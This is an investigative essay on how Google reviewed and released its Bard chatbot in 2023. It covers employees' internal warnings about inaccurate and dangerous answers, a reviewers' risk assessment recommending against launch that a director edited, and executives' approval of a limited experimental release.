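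Neither figure measures whether a chatbot's answers are true. The reviewers who later recommended blocking Bard believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and Bloomberg gave no release score for accuracy. Gennai's remarks show that Google was ready to relax at least one standard, but they don't show that it relaxed the standard at issue in the Bard decision.

### The January 2023 layoffs

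In January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Pichai told employees that the cuts would match people and roles to the company's highest priorities. Bloomberg reported that the responsible-AI staff lost at least three people, including the head of governance and programs.

Bloomberg did not make clear whether these people worked for Gennai, for Croak or for both. In March 2022 Google had counted more than 200 people in the two groups together, so three departures would be about 1.5% of the staff. The loss of the head of governance probably mattered more than the number of departures, because it came just as Google was changing its review process and preparing to release many more products. Still, Google kept its reviewers through the Bard launch. Microsoft, which was rushing out its own chatbot, laid off the remaining members of its Ethics and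 Society team in mid-March, the Times reported. Microsoft said hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics.

### The case for moving faster

Many Google engineers thought that the company had been too cautious before ChatGPT. For years employees had sent memos proposing chat features for Search, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, which drew on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Some were frustrated with the safety process because they felt that Google never turned its most advanced technology into products, for fear of bad publicity if a model showed bias. A former employee told Bloomberg that even Google engineers could struggle to get access to the company's best models and often began by experimenting with other companies' models. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had wanted a limited release of Meena, saw "some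 positive changes" coming out of the code red.

Researchers were also leaving, and in about a year people from Google had started Character.AI, Inflection and several other companies that worked on large language models. If people who build chatbots leave and release them elsewhere, Google's caution protects its reputation more than it protects the public.

Another argument was that a company learns things from a release that it cannot learn from a review. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's, but that OpenAI had the advantage of two years of public feedback. Users could give a reply a thumbs-down, for instance, and developers could train the model on such ratings. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to found Character.AI, said that engagement with its chatbots rose by more than 30% the first time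 he applied user feedback. Pichai also said that Google released Bard to gather feedback and build trust, and he praised OpenAI for giving society a chance to adapt to the technology.

Feedback helps show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, which reviewers cannot know in advance. It is less useful for catching false answers. Shazeer's figure measures how much people used his chatbots, not whether the replies were correct. People who don't know the answer to their question will often miss a plausible mistake, and raters tend to prefer confident replies. A company can also collect feedback from a small group. Google had offered a limited version of LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen since August 2022, and could have expanded that test without shortening its reviews.

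The simplest argument for moving faster was commercial. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, according to Fox Business, and ChatGPT offered another way to look things up. D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director, called it "a moment of significant vulnerability" for the company. But Google's own chatbot also threatened that income, because a single answer leaves less room for ads than a page of links. Giving a single answer could also make Google more liable for harmful or plagiarized content.

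Timnit Gebru told the Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that it might now see a threat to its core business. She doubted that sidelining the responsible-AI staff would shift much power, because they had never had any: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Gebru had worked on the research side, where staff only gave advice. Her description fits LaMDA, which reviewers and executives had both been cautious about until ChatGPT changed the executives' minds. It does not fit all of Google's ethics work, since Gennai's reviewers had refused some releases, including models that created photorealistic faces.

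### What Google's executives said in court

Google's executives had to explain the delay under oath in the fall of 2023, during the trial of a 2020 US Justice Department lawsuit that accused the company of illegally dominating online search. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Search, testified that the company had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to offer the technology to the public because its answers could be false or toxic. Google had kept it "behind the covers" while gradually developing it.

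*Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports both Raghavan's explanation for the delay and the government's. The government argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and held the technology back to protect its monopoly. It cited how quickly Google released its own tools once Microsoft entered the race. Both sides had an interest in their version. The Justice Department needed to show harm to consumers, and a deliberate delay of better technology would count as harm. Google needed an innocent reason for the delay and wanted to show that it faced strong competition. Raghavan testified that it competed every day even with travel and restaurant sites such as Expedia and Yelp (Fortune, 2023).

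Executives could have worried about false answers and about advertising at the same time, and former employees had described both worries months before the trial. The speed of the release shows that Google already had a working chatbot, which nobody disputed, but not which worry had kept the chatbot inside the company.

A government lawyer, David Dahlquist, suggested to Elizabeth Reid, by then a vice president and general manager of Search, that Google had rushed Bard out after Microsoft announced it was adding generative AI to its search engine, Bing. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reported that she denied this but admitted Bard had given "a wrong answer" at its unveiling. In testimony that Verdict also quoted, she said Microsoft's announcement had contained errors too. She called the technology "very nascent" and said Google had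 hesitated because the technology made mistakes.

On February 2, 2023, Microsoft invited a journalist from the trade publication Search Engine Land to a briefing on February 7. Google announced Bard on February 6, initially for selected testers only. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* treats this sequence as proof that Google hurried to upstage Microsoft, and mocks Reid's denial. The timing is good evidence that Google hurried the announcement, but Google did not open Bard to the public until six weeks later. The argument that it also hurried the release depends more on the Green Lane and Walker's instruction to fast-track AI projects.

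Raghavan testified that concerns about factuality had kept the technology from users, and Reid testified that it still made mistakes. The problem was therefore still unsolved when Google released Bard, but the company had become willing to offer a flawed chatbot to a limited number of people, with warnings, which is consistent with the plan to "recalibrate" risk. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had also decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of products that Google called experiments.

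Nick Fox, a Google executive who helped build its search engine, defended the company's earlier caution in May 2026. He told Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, that ChatGPT had surprised him because people embraced it even though it was slow and inaccurate. Smith asked whether Google should have abandoned its caution and released its own products sooner. Fox did not think that would have been right for the company, and said people had since shown that they did not want incorrect information. Google was by then back near the front of the field, with $110 billion in revenue in the first quarter of the year, so waiting for a competitor to go first had not ruined it. But Google had sped up its reviews and released Bard before it recovered, so its success does not show how it would have fared at its old pace.

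## What employees said about Bard before its release

A few weeks before two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard, Google asked its employees to try the chatbot, which had already made a mistake in one of the company's advertisements. Most of these employees had no part in the AI Principles review, but some posted blunt warnings in internal discussions. Their comments are less systematic than a risk assessment, and the public knows only the ones journalists chose to quote. Still, they show what people at Google could learn about Bard just by using it.

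### The announcement and the telescope error

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Google would open it first to "trusted testers" from outside the company and then to the public in the coming weeks. Google had chosen a small version of LaMDA because it needed much less computing power, so more people could use it and send feedback. Pichai promised to combine this feedback with internal testing to make sure Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information."

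The post included a short animation, which Google also ran as an advertisement on Twitter. In it, someone asks Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could share with a nine-year-old. One of Bard's suggestions was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Fortune (2023) reported that the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, and that astronomers confirmed a year later that it showed a planet. The James Webb telescope launched in 2021. Reuters (2023) was the first to report the mistake, on February 8, just before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. By then, the advertisement had received more than a million views.

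On February 8, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 9% at one point from the previous day's close of $108. They ended the day down 7.7%, which took about $100 billion off the company's value. On February 9 they fell by as much as another 5.1%, bringing the loss to about $170 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

Investors had reasons to sell besides the telescope answer, although many accounts blame it alone for the $100 billion loss. Google did not explain in Paris how or when it would build Bard into its search engine, and Microsoft had announced the day before that a version of Bing with ChatGPT's technology was already available. One analyst told Reuters that the selloff was "ChatGPT driven," while another thought Google's scramble to catch up had led to both a rushed announcement and the wrong answer. The error and the disappointing event came within hours of each other, so it is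 impossible to tell from the share price how much of the loss each caused.

Investors were also harder on Google than on Microsoft, whose demonstration contained more known errors. In *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) checked both companies' demonstrations against published sources. They found a second doubtful answer from Bard, about the months in which the constellation Orion is visible. When Bing summarized a financial report from the clothing company Gap, it gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9% instead of 3.9%. Half the figures in its table comparing Gap with Lululemon were wrong. These findings support Elizabeth Reid's later testimony that Microsoft's announcement also contained errors. They do not show that Bard was more accurate than Bing, because Microsoft had published more examples to check.

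A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the telescope error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process," and that the company was starting one that week with its trusted testers. Google had therefore advertised Bard's answer before this outside testing was properly under way. A search for the first picture of a planet outside our solar system would have exposed the mistake, so probably nobody checked the answer carefully.

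Some employees blamed management for how the week had gone. Five of them discussed the Paris event in a chat that the Department of Justice (2023) later used as a court exhibit. One called it "not a confidence inspiring preso" and asked where Pichai had been. Another wrote that Google had originally planned the event for an anniversary of its arts and culture project, and that an executive had decided about a month earlier to make it about AI. This employee said the company then dropped the idea before returning to it. If that is right, Google was considering an AI event well before Microsoft sent out its invitation on February 2, but had not prepared for it steadily. A chat among five employees doesn't show what people across the company thought, and their complaints were about the presentation rather than Bard's safety.

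### How Google's staff tested Bard

Google began having its own employees test Bard on Tuesday, February 14, before the chatbot's public release. The next day Pichai sent a memo asking everyone at the company to spend two to four hours that week on testing. "I know this moment is uncomfortably exciting," he told his staff. Business Insider, which saw the memo, reported that thousands of people inside and outside Google were already using Bard and sending feedback on the quality, safety and groundedness of its answers. TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI* put the request at two to four hours a day, which appears to be a misreading.

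Employees were to ask Bard questions and flag bad answers. Maxwell and Langley (2023), in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*, reported that Google told testers to flag any answer that suggested medical or financial advice, because a mistake there could do serious harm, and told them that Bard should not sound too human. Google wanted to use the feedback to train Bard to avoid such answers, so the exercise was mainly meant to improve a product that Google already intended to release. It is unclear whether the feedback also went to Gennai's reviewers, or whether enough bad answers would have delayed the launch.

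Dogfooding can catch errors that a small review team might miss, because thousands of employees will include some who fly planes, dive or know tax law well and can recognize a dangerous answer that looks reasonable to everyone else. But employees ask whatever occurs to them, and unless someone records every question, including those Bard answered well, nobody can tell from their complaints how often it fails. Google representatives told Fortune (2023) that the company also ran internal adversarial tests before the release. In such tests, people deliberately try to provoke harmful replies. This is a better way to find weaknesses than dogfooding, but no better for estimating how often ordinary users will run into them.

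Pichai's request came less than a month after Alphabet announced its layoffs, and some employees resented the extra work. One asked Bard about an imaginary company whose chief executive lays off 12,000 people and then sends a cheerful email inviting the rest to play with a chatbot. Bard's response described the request as inappropriate. Others used it to generate jokes about the layoffs and posted them on internal message boards, where Maxwell and Langley saw them.

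This resentment is a reason for caution about the harshest verdicts on Bard, since some testers were angry with the people who had asked for their opinion and may have been quicker to call the chatbot useless. It matters less for specific complaints, such as the one about Bard's answer on landing a plane, because colleagues could read the answer for themselves.

### The comments that Bloomberg saw

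Bloomberg's report, republished by Insurance Journal, described screenshots of an internal discussion among testers. One employee concluded that Bard was "a pathological liar," and another called it "cringe-worthy." A third, who had asked Bard how to land a plane, wrote that it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A fourth reported answers about scuba diving "which would likely result in serious injury or death."

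In February an employee posted a note in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or even egregiously wrong on simple factual questions, according to Bloomberg.

The 7,000 views show that the warning spread widely, but they do not measure support for it. People open a post out of curiosity, because a colleague sent it or because they think the author is wrong. Bloomberg reported that "many" readers agreed but did not give a number. Five hundred people could reasonably be called "many," but they would be only about 7% of those who saw the note. The people who replied may also have held stronger views than those who only read it. The reported agreement was about the quality of Bard's answers, and someone could think the answers were poor and still favor a limited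 release with warnings.

Most of the quoted objections were about quality. The complaint about false answers was sound, though calling Bard a liar is misleading, because the model predicts likely words and has no intention to deceive. Some of Google's leaders held similar views. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said after the telescope error that Google had hesitated to put Bard into a product because it was not "really ready," Business Insider reported. In 2025 Pichai said that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. His remarks do not show how much Google had fixed by March 2023.

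The comments about planes and diving concerned advice that could kill someone who followed it, which is more serious than a wrong date in a school essay. In the reviewers' risk formula, bad advice on landing a plane scores very high on magnitude and very low on frequency, because hardly anyone will consult a chatbot while flying. Questions about diving are probably more common, and people may ask them while planning a dive, when they have no particular reason to be suspicious. The tester's word "regularly" suggests that Bard gave bad landing advice repeatedly. However, Bloomberg did not publish the questions, the answers or the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot check how dangerous the advice was.

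Neither subject falls clearly under medical or financial advice, the two areas Google had told testers to watch. The testers found these dangers because they could ask about anything, which is a good argument for dogfooding. Their findings also show the limits of safeguards that work by topic. A developer can block questions about medicine doses and still miss many other subjects on which a wrong answer can injure someone.

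Employees also worried about Google's reputation. They complained that the company had rushed the announcement and that the telescope error had embarrassed it. This objection concerns harm to Google rather than to users, and the company could address it without making anyone much safer, for example by choosing its demonstrations more carefully. Labeling Bard an experiment may similarly protect Google's name by lowering expectations, but it does less to protect a diver who trusts a particular answer.

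All these comments describe Bard before its release. Google began dogfooding the chatbot five weeks before opening it to the public on March 21, and was collecting feedback to change its behavior. The comments are good evidence that employees had reported false and dangerous answers by then, but they don't establish whether the public would get the same ones.

### Employees who considered Bard safe enough

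Other people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks on its new generative AI products and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg did not report how many people held this view or what tests they relied on.

The testers reported what Bard had written, while its defenders compared it with other products, so their opinions do not necessarily contradict each other. A chatbot can give dangerous advice on diving and still give it less often than its rivals do. To settle whether Bard was safer, someone would have had to put the same questions to several chatbots and count the harmful answers.

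Even if Bard was safer than rival chatbots, that mattered only for people who would otherwise have used one of them. Google could also attract people who had never used a chatbot and who trusted Bard's answers because they trusted Google's search engine. Their alternative to Bard was often an ordinary search.

### Management's replies at the March all-hands meeting

On March 2 employees questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, at a company-wide meeting. CNBC obtained a recording, and *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) relayed CNBC's report. Google declined to comment to Mollman.

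One employee wrote on Dory, Google's internal forum for questions, that Bard and ChatGPT were "large language models, not knowledge models." The employee argued that they were good at producing text that sounded human but not at making sure it was true, and asked why their first big application should be search, where people look for true information.

"Bard is not search," Krawczyk replied. He called it a "collaborative A.I. service" and a creative companion that could spark the imagination. The distinction had some basis, since Pichai had presented Bard and the coming AI features in Search separately in his announcement. But Pichai had also promised "fresh, high-quality responses" based on information from the web, and his main example was a factual question about a telescope. Krawczyk also admitted that Google could not stop people from using Bard like a search engine. He had responded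 to the employee's concern about people relying on Bard for facts by explaining what Google intended it for.

Another employee called the first public demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened. Krawczyk answered that Bard had not launched and that Google was still testing it. This was true, but it did not explain how the wrong answer had got into an advertisement. Google opened Bard to the public 19 days later. A third employee described the launch of AI products as "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy." Pichai disagreed with the premise, saying that Google had been working on AI for a long time. He was right about that, but Google could still have rushed the release.

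None of the questions or replies that Mollman relayed from the meeting dealt with physical danger. The account therefore shows how management answered doubts about accuracy and strategy, but not how it viewed the testers' reports on flying and diving.

### Restrictions on internal forums

Several employees told Bloomberg that Google had made it harder to voice such doubts. The company had applied community guidelines to mailing lists and internal channels where people used to speak openly. Google said the guidelines were meant to reduce toxicity, but these employees saw them as a way to police speech. They also said Google kept the teams working on new AI features apart from one another, so ordinary staff could not easily see what the company was building. Ethics employees said it had become futile to speak up.

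El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist who left Google in February 2023, made a related complaint under his own name. He had co-authored a paper arguing that large AI models could not be both robust and private, and said the company questioned his participation as a Google employee. He offered to drop his Google affiliation from the paper rather than defend the work internally. He told Bloomberg that anyone who wants to stay at Google has to "serve the system and not contradict it." His case concerned published research, which Google had long reviewed more strictly than staff discussions, so it is weak evidence about the forum rules.

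Lawsuits gave employees another reason to be careful about what they wrote. In the chat about the Paris event, participants noticed that Google was now preserving their messages, apparently because it had changed its rules for keeping evidence. One of them felt unable to joke even about things unrelated to work. Companies facing litigation have to keep relevant records, so Google may not have been trying to discourage criticism, but preserving the messages could still have that effect.

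The rules clearly did not silence criticism of Bard. Thousands of employees read a colleague's post asking Google not to launch it, others mocked Pichai's request with memes, and staff challenged him at the all-hands meeting. Maxwell and Langley even cited the testing of Bard as an example of Google's tradition of open dissent. It is harder to tell how many people kept quiet, because unposted criticism leaves no record. The ethics employees complained about losing a place to speak, but they also believed that their objections would no longer change anything because releases had become the company's first priority.

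## The March 2023 risk assessment and the decision to release Bard

In March 2023 two members of Gennai's Responsible Innovation team submitted a risk assessment containing their objections to Bard. AI Principles reviews relied on these assessments. Google then opened Bard to the public on March 21. Gennai and her critics agree that she changed the assessment and sent it to senior leaders, but they disagree about what she changed and whether it was the reviewers' role to recommend against releasing an experiment.

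### The reviewers' recommendation

The reviewers recommended blocking Bard's imminent release, two people familiar with the process told The New York Times, whose report Communications Today carried. They believed that the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards.

The Times did not name the reviewers or report which statements worried them. It is also unclear how many answers they tested, or whether they had read what other employees wrote about Bard's advice on flying and scuba diving. A recommendation based on a few alarming answers would deserve less weight than one based on the failure rate across several hundred test questions.

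Bloomberg's account, published about two weeks later, differs slightly. The version that Insurance Journal republished reports that the assessment found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, but does not mention an explicit call to block the release. The difference is small in practice, because Google's report for 2022 listed a thorough rework as a possible outcome of a review, and a team could hardly do that to a chatbot and release it within days.

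The Times interviewed 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft but had only two sources for the assessment. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers and did not say how many described the assessment. The same people may have described it to both. The Times also had internal documents and a recording of Gennai, but it cited only people for its account of the assessment, so its reporters had probably not seen the assessment itself.

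Even so, the reviewers almost certainly made the recommendation. Neither Gennai nor Google denied it when they replied in April 2023, and Gennai's argument that reviewers should not have said whether to proceed would make little sense if they had not done so.

The anonymous former employee who spoke to Fox Business in early 2024 gave a harsher version, saying that the experts who reviewed the model called it unsafe and said Google should not turn it on. The article, which covers both Gemini's launch and the backlash against its pictures of people, treats Bard and Gemini as one product. But Bard ran on a version of LaMDA when it opened, and Google did not put a Gemini model into it until December 2023. The former employee's remarks about Gennai's defense and about losing to ChatGPT also fit March 2023. The claim is best read as another account of the Bard assessment, not as evidence that reviewers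 objected to Gemini's image generator.

The same person said that some employees had wanted to examine Bard's datasets and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, because early results were "concerning." One of them suggested building a tool to find out what the model had learned, but by this account the idea was rejected because Google had to get to market. The tool might have taken far longer than a few weeks to build, so refusing it doesn't show carelessness, though examining the datasets was a more modest request.

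Google dismissed the former employee's account as one person's "old claims," but at least one other person had made the same claim about the assessment. The Times had two sources for the recommendation a year earlier, and the former employee could have been only one of them.

### What Gennai changed

According to the Times' sources, Gennai removed the recommendation from the assessment and played down the severity of Bard's risks. She told the newspaper in an email that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration." Her statement to Business Insider, reported in *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), also mentioned adding risks.

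Her explanation does not contradict the claim that she removed the recommendation. If reviewers of an experiment should not say whether to proceed, their director would naturally delete such advice. Her published statements do not deny that she did so.

The two sides' accounts of the risks could both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other, because an editor can add risks to an assessment and still make it milder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewers listed five risks and rated each 8 out of 10 for severity. If Gennai added three risks and rated all eight at 4, the list would be longer, but the total would fall from 40 to 32 and no single risk would look alarming.

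Some of the lower ratings might have been right. Gennai did not specify which assumptions were inaccurate, but the reviewers may, for example, have expected Google to admit far more people than it planned to. If they had assumed 10 million users and the real plan was for 100,000, the expected number of dangerous answers would fall by a factor of 100, though the danger to each user would stay the same. A director who talks to executives may well know more than her reviewers about the size of a launch, but she would have less of an advantage in judging how badly a wrong answer about diving could hurt someone. Which kind of assumption she corrected therefore matters a good deal, but nobody has reported it.

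Managers often revise what their staff write, which is not improper in itself. The usual safeguard is to let staff who disagree attach a dissent. Google described no such procedure in its 2022 report's account of AI Principles reviews. Without one, the document that executives read might contain no trace of a recommendation the director had deleted.

Bloomberg's sources used a stronger word, saying that Gennai "overruled" the assessment. She answered that it wasn't solely her decision, because she had escalated the analysis to senior leaders. Even the former employee in Fox Business, who was hostile to her, said that she had pushed the product up to leadership, so this part of her account is probably true. "Overruled" is therefore accurate if it means that Gennai rejected her reviewers' conclusion, but it would be misleading to suggest that she alone approved the launch.

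The table shows these accounts alongside the one Google published in December 2023 in Bard's system card, a document that explains an AI product to people without technical training.

| Account | What the reviewers concluded | What Gennai did | Who approved the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times' sources, in Communications Today | Google should block the release | Removed the recommendation and played down the risks | Not stated |
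| Bloomberg's sources, in Insurance Journal | Bard was not ready and could cause harm | Overruled the assessment | Not stated |
| Gennai's own statements | Not stated, but they should not have advised on whether to proceed | Corrected assumptions, added risks and escalated the result | Senior leaders in product, research and business |
| Former employee, in Fox Business | Bard was unsafe and Google should not turn it on | Edited the responses and pushed the product up to leadership | Not stated |
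| System card, by Google | Bard needed more testing | Not mentioned | Not stated |

### The senior leaders' approval

The public account of the final decision comes from Gennai, who gave similar statements to Business Insider and Bloomberg. She told Bloomberg that the leaders had decided Google could go ahead with a limited release as an experiment, with "continuing pre-training, enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers." She did not name the leaders or say when they made the decision.

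The group to which Gennai had escalated the analysis was probably the Advanced Technology Review Council. In its 2022 report, Google described the council as a rotating committee of "senior product, research, and business executives" that also ruled on "urgent escalations." Gennai described the group's members in nearly the same words, and Business Insider called the group a committee. If it was the council, then the body that decided on Bard had put caution ahead of speed when it reviewed LaMDA in 2022, and Kent Walker had since told it that releasing AI was the company's priority.

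The leaders may have approved a safer chatbot than the one the reviewers assessed. The phrase "enhanced guardrails" suggests that Google strengthened Bard's protections after the assessment, or planned to. Google and Microsoft both told the Times that they had built filters against hate speech and content that could cause obvious harm. Such filters can recognize a slur or a request for bomb-making instructions, but they are less likely to catch a wrong answer about diving, which may look right to anyone who doesn't dive. The reviewers had complained about inaccurate statements as well as dangerous ones.

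Continuing pre-training could have done little for Bard's first users and would mostly have protected people who used later versions. Pre-training is the first stage of training, and Google wrote in the system card that it takes so much time and computing power that developers can seldom repeat it, whereas they can adjust a finished model relatively quickly. Gennai may have used the term loosely, since the Times reported her as referring only to continuing training.

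Google limited the release. On March 21, Hsiao and Collins announced that people in the United States and Britain could sign up for access, and that Google had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard helpful and on topic. Google told users in a pop-up window that Bard was an experiment and would not always get things right. The same day, Pichai warned employees in a memo that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023). He described the company as still in the early stages of a long journey with AI. The two reviewers also expected Bard to make mistakes, but they saw this as a reason to wait.

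Google's leaders may not have known about the recommendation when they approved the launch. Gennai said she escalated "the resulting analysis," which means the version with her changes. Executives who received a list of risks without a verdict could easily have taken it for a routine assessment, because every review finds some risks. Somebody may have told them about the disagreement in person. Google told the Times it had released Bard as a limited experiment "because of those debates," which would mean its leaders knew people had objected. But in the Times' article, "those debates" could refer to the dispute over this assessment or to years of argument at Google about generative AI.

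The reviewers' objections cannot be the reason Google called Bard an experiment, which counts against the narrower reading on that point. Google was already presenting Bard as an experiment when it announced the chatbot on February 6, according to Search Engine Land, more than three weeks before the reviewers submitted their assessment. Their objections may still have led to a tighter cap or a clearer warning.

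Google did not address the edited document in its reply to Business Insider. A representative said the company was pleased with Bard's early reception and that commentators and users recognized it had released Bard "conservatively, with significant caution and limits."

### Whether reviewers could object to an experiment

Gennai argued in her email to the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers should not weigh in on whether to proceed. The former employee, who rejected her argument in crude terms, told Fox Business that Gennai had called Bard a preview product and had said that review steps were not typical for demos. This second version goes further, because it implies that Bard might not have needed the review at all. But it comes secondhand from a critic, so the version in her email deserves more attention.

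Several of Google's own documents support part of this account. Under the third AI Principle, developers should test some technologies in constrained environments and monitor them after release, which describes a limited experiment fairly well. When Google explained its new review structure in December 2018, it assigned "initial assessments" to the Responsible Innovation team and left the most complex questions to a council of senior executives. Google's one-page summary of the process also says that the council makes the decision when an application might affect several products, as a general-purpose chatbot could. The 2022 risk framework was meant to help reviewers identify harms and to help "decision-makers" reach better outcomes, which suggests that reviewers and decision-makers were different people.

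These documents show that two reviewers could not stop Bard on their own authority, but not that they had to keep their opinion to themselves. A reviewer who cannot block a release can still recommend against it, and the people making the decision would want to know.

Google's other descriptions of the process treat such advice as part of the reviewers' job. Its 2022 report does not exempt experiments from launch guidance, and both the one-page summary and a post from the same year allow for a refusal. The new framework also required reviewers to weigh a product's risks against the harm of not launching it, a comparison that has little purpose unless it leads to a view on whether to launch.

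Google had also taken concerns about small or early tests seriously before Bard. It put AI Test Kitchen through several reviews, blocked pictures of people even in its employees' tests of Imagen, and turned down a limited release of Meena. However, Google's leadership made the Meena decision, and it is unclear from the published account of AI Test Kitchen whether its reviewers advised on the launch itself.

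The Principles contain no exception for experiments either, so before March 21 someone had to conclude that Bard's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. That did not have to be the reviewers, but Google employed them to study the risks. Two months earlier, Gennai and Marian Croak had told readers in a post they both signed that Google's new report explained "how we make tough decisions on what or what not to launch."

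Gennai may have been relying on an internal rule that Google has never published. A company could reasonably ask reviewers of small tests to list the dangers and leave the decision to executives, who know more about the benefits. If Google had such a rule, two of its reviewers either did not know about it or ignored it.

Under such a rule, whoever called a product an experiment would also decide how much the reviewers could say about it. The label would be less of a problem if it had a strict meaning. Researchers usually decide before an experiment how many people will take part, when it will end and what result would make them stop. In their launch post, Hsiao and Collins gave no limit on the number of users, no end date and no result that would lead Google to withdraw Bard. This was the first version of a product that Google intended to keep, and they wrote that Google would add countries,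 languages and capabilities.

The case for releasing first and judging later also depends on what can go wrong. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that month, which the Times saw, that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems the company could fix afterwards. Google can correct the scientific name of a houseplant after a user complains, but it can't undo an injury to a diver who has followed bad advice. A limited release exposes fewer people to such an answer, and it makes most sense when the mistakes are reversible. The reviewers thought some of Bard's statements were dangerous, so their view on whether to proceed was more relevant than it would have been for a chatbot that was merely unreliable.

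Google's senior leaders could still have rejected Bard in March 2023. If they were the review council, they had held LaMDA back the year before. Pichai, as chief executive, could also have delayed the launch. But under Gennai's rule, the people who had examined Bard most closely for possible harms could only list the risks. Any objection had to come from the executives themselves, at a time when Pichai was pressing for releases.

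### Google's account in the system card

Nine months after the launch, Google gave its own account of the review in the system card attached to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*. Google said the AI Principles team had "conducted a risk assessment and review of Bard," and that the team's recommendations led to additional "deep-dive dogfooding and adversarial testing" on safety, accountability and inclusion, to prepare for the first experimental release and later updates. It said teams across the company then made sure Bard had appropriate mitigations before launch. Google did not mention any objection to the launch, any change to the assessment or any decision by senior leaders.

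This account is compatible with the Times' report. Reviewers who think a chatbot isn't ready will normally ask for more testing, and Google could truthfully report that request while omitting the advice to block the release. Google could also overrule its reviewers without breaking its promise to release generative AI only with the recommended or required mitigations in place, because advice not to launch is not a mitigation.

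The dates fit less well, because if the extra testing followed the March assessment, Google had at most 20 days for Gennai's changes, the leaders' decision and a round of testing that it later called extensive. Employees had begun testing Bard internally on February 14. It seems more likely that the recommendations in the system card came from an earlier stage of the review, perhaps before February 14, and that the two reviewers wrote their assessment after seeing some of the results. In that case their objection would carry more weight, because the testing would have failed to reassure them. The card gives no dates to confirm this.

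Google gave inconsistent dates elsewhere in the report, placing Bard's "initial launch" in May in one passage and in early 2023 in another. It said at the start of the card that the information applied only to the version of Bard released in December 2023, but the passage on the review also covers the first release. Readers therefore cannot assume that people who signed up in March had every safeguard on the list.

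The launch post confirms some of the safeguards. In March, Bard had a "Google it" button that suggested searches for checking an answer, and the pop-up warned of mistakes. Google also wrote in the card that it had told users which tasks Bard was useful for, including brainstorming, first drafts and quick summaries of complex topics. Hsiao and Collins also suggested on the first day that people ask Bard to explain quantum physics in simple terms. But someone who asks for that wants a correct explanation and usually cannot spot a wrong one, so these descriptions of Bard's uses did not steer people away from questions of fact.

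Most of the measures that the card lists as preceding the launch gave users information. Google described what Bard was for, warned users to double-check its answers, and stated in a privacy notice that they should not rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. The search button and feedback channels helped people find or report errors after Bard had made them. The card also lists filters and classifiers, which can stop a harmful reply before anyone reads it, but it lists them separately, without dates, as outcomes of "ongoing" reviews. The adversarial testing may also have led engineers to change the model. The card alone doesn't show whether Google had made dangerous answers rarer before March 21 or had mainly warned people about them.

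The card also says that Google's teams measured how often Bard gave unsafe responses, and that Trust and Safety checked that the rates met "launch goals." If Google had such goals in March, Bard's results would have given it either a much clearer reason to delay than the opinion of two reviewers or a good answer to them. Google published neither the goals nor the results, and wrote that details of its safety strategy were confidential because publishing them could put users at risk.

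The lack of a published objection is weak evidence that there was none. Google has published cases in which its reviewers turned a project down, including the credit-scoring product that a Google Cloud committee rejected in 2019. Those refusals stood, and they reflected well on the process. A company has much less reason to publish advice it did not follow, particularly after two news organizations have criticized that decision. In a separate explainer, Google wrote that it had launched Bard as an experiment in March 2023 and had expanded its capabilities since then, "always in accordance with our AI Principles." That assurance covers the expansion, and the explainer does not address the dispute over the first release.

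### The records that could settle the dispute

Neither Google nor the news organizations have published the assessment. Its edit history, with the reviewers' original text and each of Gennai's changes, would be the most useful record. It would show whether she deleted a recommendation to block the release, which severity ratings she lowered and which risks she added. It might also show which assumptions she considered inaccurate, so readers could check them against what Google knew at the time.

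To establish what the senior leaders knew, one would need the version they received and the minutes of their discussion rather than the edit history. If the reviewers' advice appears in the minutes, the leaders considered the objection and decided against it. Otherwise, they may have approved Bard without knowing that two of the company's specialists wanted to stop it, which would be a more serious failure of the process.

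Settling the argument over experiments requires a different document, a written rule on what reviewers may recommend. If Google had told its reviewers before March 2023 not to advise on whether an experiment should proceed, Gennai was enforcing company policy, however unwise. If not, she limited the reviewers' role herself, during the most important review her team had carried out. Some of these records may still exist, because by February 2023 Google was preserving at least some of its employees' messages for litigation.

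## What Bard's release showed about the warnings

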